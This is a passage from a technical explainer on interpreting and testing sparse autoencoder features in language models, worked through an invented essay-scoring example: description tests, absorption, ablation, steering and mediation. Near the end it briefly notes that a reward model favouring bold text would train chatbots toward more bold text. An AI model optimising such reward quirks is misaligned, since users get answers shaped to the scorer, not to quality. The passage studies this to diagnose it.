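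Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues sorted each feature's active excerpts by strength, split them into tenths, and tested the descriptions on each tenth. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting texts where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the texts where it was weakly active. Sampling from the whole range corrects this, but the description may become too vague to be useful. In the invented case, the weaker activations might include "some people in my class", which has nothing to do with opposing views and would show that the feature responds to the stock phrase.

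A 32-token excerpt, about two sentences, is too short to show why a feature fired if the feature responds to a conclusion that contradicts the introduction. Paulo and colleagues left these long-range features for later work, but anyone explaining essay scores will probably need longer excerpts for some features.

Texts that don't activate a feature show the limits of its meaning. *Group-SAE* (2024), a study of training SAEs with less compute, gives the describing model 10 active excerpts and 10 random ones per feature. Random excerpts are easy to rule out, since almost any description of the "some people" feature excludes a cake recipe. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the pipeline, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but this is only clear from texts where "stop" appears in other contexts.

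One way to find such near misses is to take texts where features with similar decoder directions fire but the feature in question does not. Another is to search the essays for passages that fit the draft description but do not activate the feature. The draft then needs revising, and the search starts again. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to run this loop, proposing, refining and ranking hypotheses about a feature.

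The texts should come both from the data that the model scores and from general web text. Web text alone may lack the relevant cases. In the web sample that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the 131,000 features of one Gemma 2 9B SAE never fired, compared with only 1% in a collection closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that separates good school essays from bad ones could also never fire on web text, or fire on only a few unrepresentative examples. Essays alone may be too narrow. If all the invented essays discuss school uniforms, a feature for uniforms and a feature for clothing look identical, but web text can reveal the difference.

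Paulo and colleagues found that describing features from the SAE's own training data or from other text made little difference to the descriptions' average score. But the scores of individual features can change a lot while the average stays stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions on four collections of text. For one small model, the average score in a common test stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the scores of individual features barely agreed from one collection to the next. Some of this disagreement may be real, since a feature can respond to one thing in computer code and another in encyclopedia articles. But part of it is noise, because scores also disagreed between two collections of ordinary web text. A description meant to explain essay scores should at least pass its test on essays.

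### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A description can be tested like a classifier, by using it to predict where the feature fires in new texts. The test has three common versions, and in each one a language model makes the predictions.

In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023, the model uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This method takes a lot of compute and favors broad descriptions. EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

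In detection, the model is given whole excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Detection needs about a sixth of the input tokens that simulation does, so it can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. It is also a more lenient test, because the description only has to identify the right kind of text, not the exact token. Karvonen and colleagues use this kind of test in their benchmark.

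In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. This tests whether a description identifies the right tokens, but it can miss a failure to specify the right context. For a feature that activates on "stop" only in certain contexts, the description "the word stop" would still do well if the incorrect marks always fell on other words. A description that passes fuzzing but fails detection probably names the right words but omits the condition under which they matter.

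Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

### When accuracy flatters a description

Suppose the example feature fires on 40 of 1,000 essays. A careful reader judges that the description "mentions an opposing view" fits 100 of the essays, and the feature fires on 30 of those.

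| Invented essays | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Description does not fit | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The description correctly predicts whether the feature fires on 30 + 890 = 920 of the 1,000 essays, an accuracy of 92%. Predicting that the feature never fires would be 96% accurate, because it fires on only 40 essays. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Recall is the share of firing essays that the description fits, which is a decent 30/40 = 75%. Precision is the share of fitting essays on which the feature fires, which is only 30/100 = 30%, so most essays that mention an opposing view don't activate the feature.

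Many tests use equal numbers of active and silent texts, so "never fires" scores only 50%. But these balanced tests overstate a description's precision when silent texts are more common in the data. Here, the description wrongly fits 70 of the 960 silent essays, or 7.3%, so its precision in a balanced test would be 0.75/(0.75 + 0.073), or about 91%, compared with 30% in the essays. An analyst can avoid this by computing precision on a random sample of the essays, or by adding near misses to the test.

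In this case, the 70 essays without activation would help find a better description. If they introduce objections with "critics say" or "on the other hand", and the 10 unexpected activations are on sentences like "some people in my class have a dog", the feature responds to the phrase "some people" rather than to objections.

### Whether a feature fires on similar texts

Another possible explanation for the 30% is that the feature represents opposing views but fails to fire on many of them. In that case, no description would be both simple and accurate.

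When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its description, either the description or the feature may be at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these possibilities by testing the feature without the description. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 excerpts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. If the feature fired on nine of the 10, the description would be at fault, and if it fired on three, the feature would be.

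They tested features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on five or fewer of their 10 new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two. So about 6% of the features with high-scoring descriptions did not reliably detect what they seemed to represent. Chance could explain some of the 82, since a feature that fires 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer of 10 texts, but it cannot plausibly explain the 23.

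Some generated texts may have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini missed the intended meaning. To check this, human annotators compared generated texts with the feature's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The sample was small and at least one annotator was an author of the study, but the result makes bad generation an unlikely explanation for the failures.

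The 6% may be too low for SAE features in general, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when their examples were cut short. This removed most features of the largest SAEs and left the more common and simpler ones. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, which is another reason to prefer a moderate width for explaining scores.

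### Shortcuts in the test data

A high score is weak evidence for a description if the test is easy to pass without the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found this problem in fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. He examined 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features from GPT-2 small. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them had the strongest activation on the middle token. The marks in the silent excerpts almost never fell there.

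A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and silent excerpts. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838, which happens to be about what the poor description of the invented feature would get.

The website had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code and had to infer which version of the code the website used. If the marks in the silent excerpts had fallen at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would no longer be statistically clear. But a simpler rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969. In 27 newer tests of Gemma features with longer excerpts, the middle-token rule dropped to 0.552, while the counting rule scored 0.981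 and the models scored 0.794.

The models rarely followed the middle-token cue in the few excerpts where it pointed to the wrong answer, so its presence doesn't show that they relied on it. Chen also tested whether a related cue changes which descriptions score best, using simulation with a commercial model on 49 features. The average score dropped from 0.478 on the website's excerpts to 0.331 on excerpts cut at random positions, but the two rankings were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73). The evidence so far is a reason not to take the scores at face value, but it doesn't show that the order of the features is wrong.

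A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled, so that each feature gets another feature's description. If the shuffled descriptions score almost as well as the real ones, the test is measuring something other than how well the descriptions fit their features. In Chen's simulation on randomly cut excerpts, shuffling reduced the score from 0.331 to 0.013, so the model must have used the descriptions.

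Scores also depend heavily on which example texts are drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When they redrew the examples from the same collection, the figure for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the description affected detection little but fuzzing a lot, and they consider fuzzing unreliable on its own.

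That is hard to reconcile with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings in the earlier study, though the two studies used different models, texts and scorers. For the 20 or so features at the top of an essay ranking, an analyst can run detection on several draws and read the failures instead of relying on a single score.

### Splitting and absorption

Even accurate descriptions can mislead when one concept is spread over several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to check.

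In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs has separate features for words starting with lower-case "l" and words starting with upper-case "L". Chanin and colleagues detect splits by predicting the concept from the best feature, then from the best two, and so on. If an additional feature clearly improves the prediction, it probably represents another part of the concept.

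Splitting is harmless if the reader notices it. Suppose the invented essay's list has separate features for citing books, articles and websites, worth 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. Each ranks below a spelling feature worth 0.12, so spelling seems to matter more than citations, but together the citation features are worth 0.25, about twice as much as spelling. Grouping features with similar descriptions and decoder directions before ranking them prevents this mistake.

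Absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, is harder to notice. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, the feature for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply, but it barely changed if they first took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature's decoder direction.

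The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one concept implies another. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. For the word "short", the SAE must reconstruct a + b. Two features, each with an activation of 1, add 2λ to the training loss. A single feature with the direction (a + b)/√2 and an activation of √2 reconstructs the same vector and adds only 1.41λ. The SAE gets a lower loss by learning the combined direction and turning off the "starts with S" feature for this word. In a small artificial dataset, Chanin and colleagues got absorption when one concept always implied another, and none when the concepts were independent. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones.

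Absorption makes a list of top features misleading about what caused a score. If the citation feature misses newspaper citations because a feature for newspaper names has absorbed them, the list seems to show that the newspaper's name raised the score and the citation had no effect. The description "newspaper names" can still be accurate about when that feature fires. Ordinary detection tests will not reveal the problem, because random texts on which the citation feature is silent rarely contain newspaper citations.

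A linear probe can help detect absorption, where another feature fires in place of the main one. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the first letter of words, then looked for words where the probe succeeded but the main features were silent. Their method counts only clear cases, where one other feature takes over completely, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. Applying the same approach to citations takes a few hundred labelled passages. The likely absorbers are features that fire on the passages the main features miss and whose decoder directions partly align with the probe's.

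### Reading a feature from its weights

These methods all start from texts, but one can also examine a feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the model's activations. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the model's final activation with a vector for that token. Ranking tokens by the dot product of their vectors with the decoder direction therefore shows which ones the feature promotes most directly.

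Sometimes the tokens a feature promotes make sense when the texts that activate it do not. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on unrelated function words and punctuation, and Llama did not identify a pattern in them. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". A good description would be "promotes female pronouns", which covers the feature's effect rather than when it fires.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often such lists are readable. A feature passed if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. Readable lists were common in Gemma's early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These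 shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the pattern across layers was stable when they changed the thresholds.

Llama's early features were easier to interpret through input tokens than through output tokens. Comparing the encoder with the input token vectors showed which words activate a feature. Gemma showed no such difference, probably because it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

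Liu and Deng also checked the lists by ablation, removing one feature at a time from texts that strongly activated it. They paired each feature that had passed with one of similar size that had failed and was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the passing feature changed the logit of its top token more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for failing ones. The token lists therefore reflect real effects, at least on the listed tokens.

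For a rating prompt, the same calculation shows whether a feature directly promotes "4" over "3", but it leaves out any effect a middle-layer feature has through later layers.

Some features mainly influence attention. Liu and Deng used weights alone to identify features that change which earlier tokens a position attends to. Removing these features changed that attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparable features, based on the median in each comparison. In Gemma, this influence was strongest in the middle layers, where readable token lists were rarest and where the search for score features usually starts. A feature there may carry information about an objection from the second paragraph to the end of the prompt without promoting any particular word. Neither its token list nor a description of its active texts would reveal its effect on the score, so measuring that effect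 requires an intervention.

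## Testing whether a feature changes the score

The gradient estimate for the invented "some people" feature is 0.30. To measure the feature's contribution directly, an analyst changes only that feature in the activation, runs the remaining layers and records the new score.

Activation data can't replace this test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations between features and outputs don't in general determine what an intervention will do. Ordinary texts show only how the output varies along the directions in which their activations differ. Two models can give the same outputs on all of those texts and still respond differently to an edit in some other direction, so the correlations don't determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

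In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing the results, but the overall figures are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient estimates predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had an effect, compared with 17–35% for regressions on activations.

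### Removing, averaging and adding

There are three common interventions. Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

h_new = h − z_i d_i

Replacement by the average sets the feature to its mean activation z̄_i over some reference texts:

h_new = h + (z̄_i − z_i) d_i

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the feature's decoder direction:

h_new = h + α d_i

All three edit the original activation, so they leave the reconstruction error unchanged. A variant called clamping sets the feature to the same value at every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use clamping for their experiments in *Steering LLMs?*.

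Ablating a feature and replacing it with its average often give nearly the same result, because a feature active on only a few tokens has an average close to zero. The results differ for features that are active on nearly every token. Later layers may never have received an activation without such a feature, so ablating it could disrupt them for that reason alone. The average also depends on what the analyst averages over. Nourbakhsh and colleagues average each text's highest activation, which gives a much larger number than averaging over tokens. Replacing a feature with that number can strengthen it where it was weak.

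Steering can add a feature to a text that lacks it, which ablation cannot do. It can also subtract more of a feature than is present. For example, subtracting 5 d_i at a token where the feature has an activation of 2.0 leaves a contribution of −3 d_i. Feature activations are never negative, so the result may be unlike anything the model produces by itself.

The analyst also has to choose the tokens at which to ablate the feature. Testing its whole contribution at a layer requires ablating it at every token where it is active, because ablating it only at the last token misses any contribution that later layers move there from earlier tokens.

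### A test on the invented essay

Before running the test, it helps to write down the feature, layer, tokens, intervention strengths and expected direction of the score change. The test essays should not have been used to rank or name the feature. They should include some that don't activate it. Ablating the feature must leave those essays' scores exactly unchanged, which is a useful check of the code.

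If the feature is active in 4% of essays and adds 0.25 to the score of each, its average effect over all essays is only 0.01, because it has no effect on the rest. The 0.25 measures how much the feature matters when it is present, and the 0.01 measures how much it matters to the model's grading overall.

For simplicity, suppose the feature is active at a single token of the invented essay, with z = 2.0. Ablating it there gives the following result.

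| Invented essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.50 |
| Feature removed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |

The score drops by 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.30, so the slope averages 0.125 rather than 0.15 as the feature is removed. If the slope falls steadily, removing half the feature should lower the score by about 0.14. Testing this and a few other strengths shows whether the effect grows smoothly. If removing half the feature changes nothing but removing all of it lowers the score by 0.25, the effect has a threshold, and a single number is a poor summary of it.

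Any edit can disturb a model, so the next step is to repeat the test at the same token with an edit of equal size in a random direction. The feature's decoder direction has length 1 and its activation is 2.0, so the random edit should also have length 2.0. If the feature edit changes the score by −0.25 and the random edit changes it by −0.03, the net effect of the feature is −0.25 − (−0.03) = −0.22.

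The test needs more than one random direction, because the spread of their effects matters as much as the average. The feature clearly stands out if 50 random directions all change the score by less than 0.05, but not if a quarter of them change it by 0.20 or more, even when the average change is −0.03.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control, since later layers may respond more to real features than to arbitrary directions. A stricter control is to remove other features, as Liu and Deng did in their matched pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this with groups of features, matched by how often and how strongly they are active. On one task, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average.

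The analyst should then check whether the ablation changes other outputs. If it also lowers the model's rating of the essay's spelling by 0.25, the feature probably affects a general impression of quality, or how the model uses the scale. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the target by the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the intervention affected the target about as much as everything else.

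The last check is to recompute the total probability on the valid ratings, before normalisation, with the intervention in place. The comparison is fine if the total falls from 0.97 to 0.96, but if strong steering reduces it to 0.30, the expected score leaves out the 70% of the probability that is on other answers.

### Predicting mistakes without causing them

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, which gave about 1.5 million prompts. Classifiers based on SAE features at the last token of the prompt predicted, with an average AUC of 0.715, whether the model would answer wrongly.

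To find out whether such features cause the mistakes, they selected 55 for the main test. These had passed their screen for artefacts and had decoder directions that favored either the correct answer or its strongest competitor. For each feature, they chose up to ten test prompts on which it was most active, then ablated it, replaced its activation with the average, and steered it upward at three strengths. They measured the margin between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, and used other active features, chosen at random, as controls.

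| Where they changed the feature | Average change in margin, selected features | Average change in margin, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

These averages ignore the direction of each change. The selected features had somewhat more influence than random ones in the question and the options. At the last token, they had less influence than random ones, although the features there could predict mistakes.

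The interventions rarely changed an answer. Changing a selected feature in the question or the options corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for a random feature. The difference is statistically clear, but the selected features produced only 35 corrections in more than 41,000 interventions, and the same interventions turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones. The features seem to affect the answers' relative scores without consistently favouring right or wrong answers.

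Steering strength also had irregular effects. Quadrupling the upward steering raised the average change in margin from 0.164 to 0.268, but the effect increased steadily in only about half of the feature-prompt pairs. The random features also didn't exactly match the selected ones in frequency or edit size. After adjustment for edit size, the selected features' advantage remained clear only in the answer options.

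A large effect can mislead, because a feature that is active on most prompts can strongly influence the output without being specifically related to mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method for comparison. Its features changed the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as the selected features, but did not detectably correct more answers. They were active a median of 58% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the selected features.

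For essay scores, the equivalent test would be to take a feature that predicts disagreement with human markers, ablate it on new essays, and check whether the scores move toward the markers' grades more often than away from them.

### The same feature at several strengths

A single steering run can give the wrong idea of what a feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compare single features, groups of features and random directions, each at several strengths. One feature they steered in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, is most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered this feature while the model answered questions about itself, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

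| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the feature at +500 removed the disclaimers, and the model began to write about being deep in contemplation. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it should not remove them. An analyst who tested only negative strengths would have missed this and confirmed the description "AI disclaimer".

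However, much of the text at +500 was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeating phrases and kept a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The usual automatic check for repeated words and very short answers did not detect the problem. Steering damaged the text less in Gemma 2 2B. At a strength of −200, a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and increased the share of answers using a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Almost all of these answers were as varied as unsteered text.

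Such switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features of the Qwen model and found no other switch in which the answers stayed coherent. Another feature seemed to reverse its effect at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at that value were word loops or nonsense.

A group of features can have effects that none of its members has alone. Suppressing three Qwen features together at −500 made the model write recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients, while suppressing any one of them at that strength left the recipes intact. By a strict count, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes. Random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers. Those directions also caused other damage, including reducing vocabulary variety by about a third, so comparing against a random direction isn't the same as comparing against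 the unchanged model.

The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the activation. The average length was about 1,577 in the Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model, so a strength of 500 adds a vector about a third as long as the activation in the Qwen model and 14 times as long in the Llama model. It makes more sense to choose strengths relative to the feature's own range. If the feature's highest activation in ordinary essays is 4, an analyst could test strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the invented essay. A one-token rating can't fall into a loop, so the analyst has to check for breakdown using the probability the model gives to valid ratings.

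### Detecting a property and acting on it

A description based on the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes. The paper gives each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much the probability and rank of a token from the list rise when the researchers strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

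In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were usually high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the layers. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored highly on both.

A feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering the model strongly with this feature produced "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

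In the middle layers, where the search for score features usually starts, both scores tended to be low. A low output score in these layers is not a reason to drop a feature, since the feature can affect the rating without promoting any particular word.

Features with good descriptions might still be better for interventions on average. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity, trained on three language models. For each SAE, they measured how well the feature descriptions did in a detection test and how well the features steered the model's writing. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two measures was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better descriptions therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared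 with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative with about 520. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering worked much better and the correlation disappeared. They compared whole SAEs, so their results don't show how likely a single well-described feature is to affect a score. But the results give little support for choosing features by the quality of their descriptions without testing them by intervention.

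Results from AI agents show a similar gap. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among about 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts chose. For steering, the best agent's features scored 31.47 and the experts' 57.75. Tan and colleagues counted only improvement over the better of two baselines, the unsteered model and a random direction of equal size, so general disruption can't explain the experts' advantage.

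### Simpler ways to steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with SAE features to simpler steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the descriptions of public SAE features. For each concept, a method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A model that writes only about bridges therefore scores zero if it ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

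SAE features steered the model poorly. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best. SAE features also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average activation on texts with it, then steers along the result. Arad and colleagues later repeated the SAE part of the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The scores below are out of 2.

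| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

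Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable AI judge may explain that part. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering raised the score by about 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. With filtering, SAE features still reach the level of some methods that need labelled examples.

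Jørgensen and Hansen go further and argue that the descriptions were at fault. They matched features with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the steering scores were about as high as the LoRA result in *AxBench*. They write in their subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", and the SAEs did beat difference-in-means, but not prompting.

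The comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, while the LoRA result comes from the original concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because tags like "baseball" are easier to follow than many automatic descriptions. The method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Overall, SAE features seem able to steer much better than they did in the first results if someone chooses them carefully, but prompting still seems better for controlling a model.

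Performing worse than prompting is not a serious problem for a feature used to explain a score, because a prompt changes the model's instructions and doesn't reveal which internal features affected the original rating. Performing worse than difference-in-means would matter more, because that method also gives a direction inside the model. For example, an analyst could find a direction by subtracting the average activation of essays without an opposing view from that of essays with one. If removing this direction lowers the score much more than removing the feature does, then the feature probably covers only part of how the model represents opposing views, or the direction includes other properties that those essays share.

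### Changing the text

Ablation shows that the invented feature affects the score, but not that its description is right. To test the description, the analyst edits the described property in the text, replacing the sentence about the opposing view with one of the same length that supports the writer's position. The edit as a whole lowers the score by 0.40, from 3.50 to 3.10.

To see how much of this passes through the feature, the analyst runs the edited essay again with the feature held at its original activation of 2.0:

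h_new = h + (2.0 − z_edited) d_i

With the feature held fixed, the edit lowers the score by 0.25, to 3.25, instead of by 0.40. The difference, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, is the part of the effect that passes through the feature. The other 0.25 reaches the score by other routes, such as other features or the reconstruction error. Statisticians call this a mediation analysis.

The subtraction assumes additivity, meaning that changing the feature shifts the score by the same amount in both versions of the essay. A fourth run can test this by scoring the original essay with the feature set to its value in the edited one.

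| Invented essay | Feature at its original value | Feature at its edited value |
|---|---|---|
| With the opposing view | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Without the opposing view | 3.25 | 3.10 |

The feature changes the score by 0.15 in both rows, so additivity holds. If the fourth run had given 3.28 instead of 3.35, the feature would change the score by 0.22 in the original essay and 0.15 in the edited one, and no single number would describe the effect that passes through it. The softmax is likely to cause small differences of this kind, and using the difference between two rating logits as the score avoids that source.

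The 0.15 can be less than the 0.25 from ablation because ablation removes the whole feature, whereas the edit may only weaken it. If the slope falls steadily as before, a drop in activation from 2.0 to 0.9 would account for 0.15. Perhaps the new sentence also begins with "some people", and the feature responds partly to that phrase.

The analyst can make two more edits to test whether the feature responds to the phrase "some people" or to the opposing view, one removing only the opposing view and the other removing only the phrase. If the feature stays active only after the first edit, it responds to the phrase. The analyst should also add opposing views to essays that lack them, and use several wordings, because any single edit may also change the essay's tone or fluency.

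To hold a feature fixed while changing the sentence, the analyst has to match tokens in the new sentence to tokens in the original. If the new sentence has a different number of tokens, the analyst has to decide where to put the feature back. Writing replacements with the same number of tokens is easier than working out the alignment afterwards.

### What the results can prove

If an ablation has no effect, the score doesn't depend on that feature for those texts, at that layer, when the rest of the model is left intact. The model may still use the property the feature represents. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Removing a feature for the correct name reduced that name's lead over the other by an average of 0.67 logits, from a typical lead of 3.71. Even with 15 such features removed, the model chose the correct name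 in 98% of cases.

The choice of SAE can also decide the result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on only one token (a word or word piece). On the same base model, removing such features had lasting effects with two families of SAEs. With a third, Llama Scope, the token's rank recovered to within a factor of two of its previous value 96–98% of the time. An analyst who had tried only Llama Scope might have concluded that the model didn't need the removed information.

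Some properties are also spread over many features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that fear relies on a concentrated set of features, while disgust is more diffuse and overlaps with anger. Removing one feature would therefore be a weak test for disgust. A stronger test is to ablate the whole group of related features and compare the effect with that of ablating matched groups of the same size, since removing more features does more general damage.

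Some null results come from mistakes in the test. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one test on a small artificial model gave an effect of exactly 0.0. The feature's direction was opposite to that of the property it matched, so steering it "on" pushed the output below zero, and the model sets negative values to zero. Before accepting a null result, it helps to check that the feature was active, that the edit changed the activation, and that steering with the opposite sign also has no effect.

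If ablating the feature lowers the scores of new essays clearly more than the controls do, the feature's contribution to the activation helps produce those scores. The feature's description may still be wrong, and the property it describes may also affect the scores through other routes.

Steering a feature can change the score even if the feature has no effect on ordinary scores, because the analyst may set it to a strength it never reaches in a real essay. Suppose a feature's highest activation in 1,000 essays is 4, and it raises the score only when the analyst steers it to 20. The model can respond to the feature's direction, but the feature doesn't explain the score of any of those essays.

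## What features showed about reward models and AI judges

Reward models suit this method because they output a single number per answer. The change in that number after ablating a feature is the feature's effect, with no rating tokens to choose or softmax to account for. Reward models are also trained on pairs of answers with a known human preference, so an analyst can check whether a feature that raises the reward is more common in the answers people preferred.

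Developers use reward models to train chatbots. If a reward model scores answers higher for using bold text, chatbots trained with it will tend to use more bold text, whether or not it improves their answers.

### "I don't know", web addresses and thanks

An early study of this kind, posted on an online forum in 2024, examined an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was based on the language model GPT-J and trained on human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs covered six layers, with about 32,000 features each.

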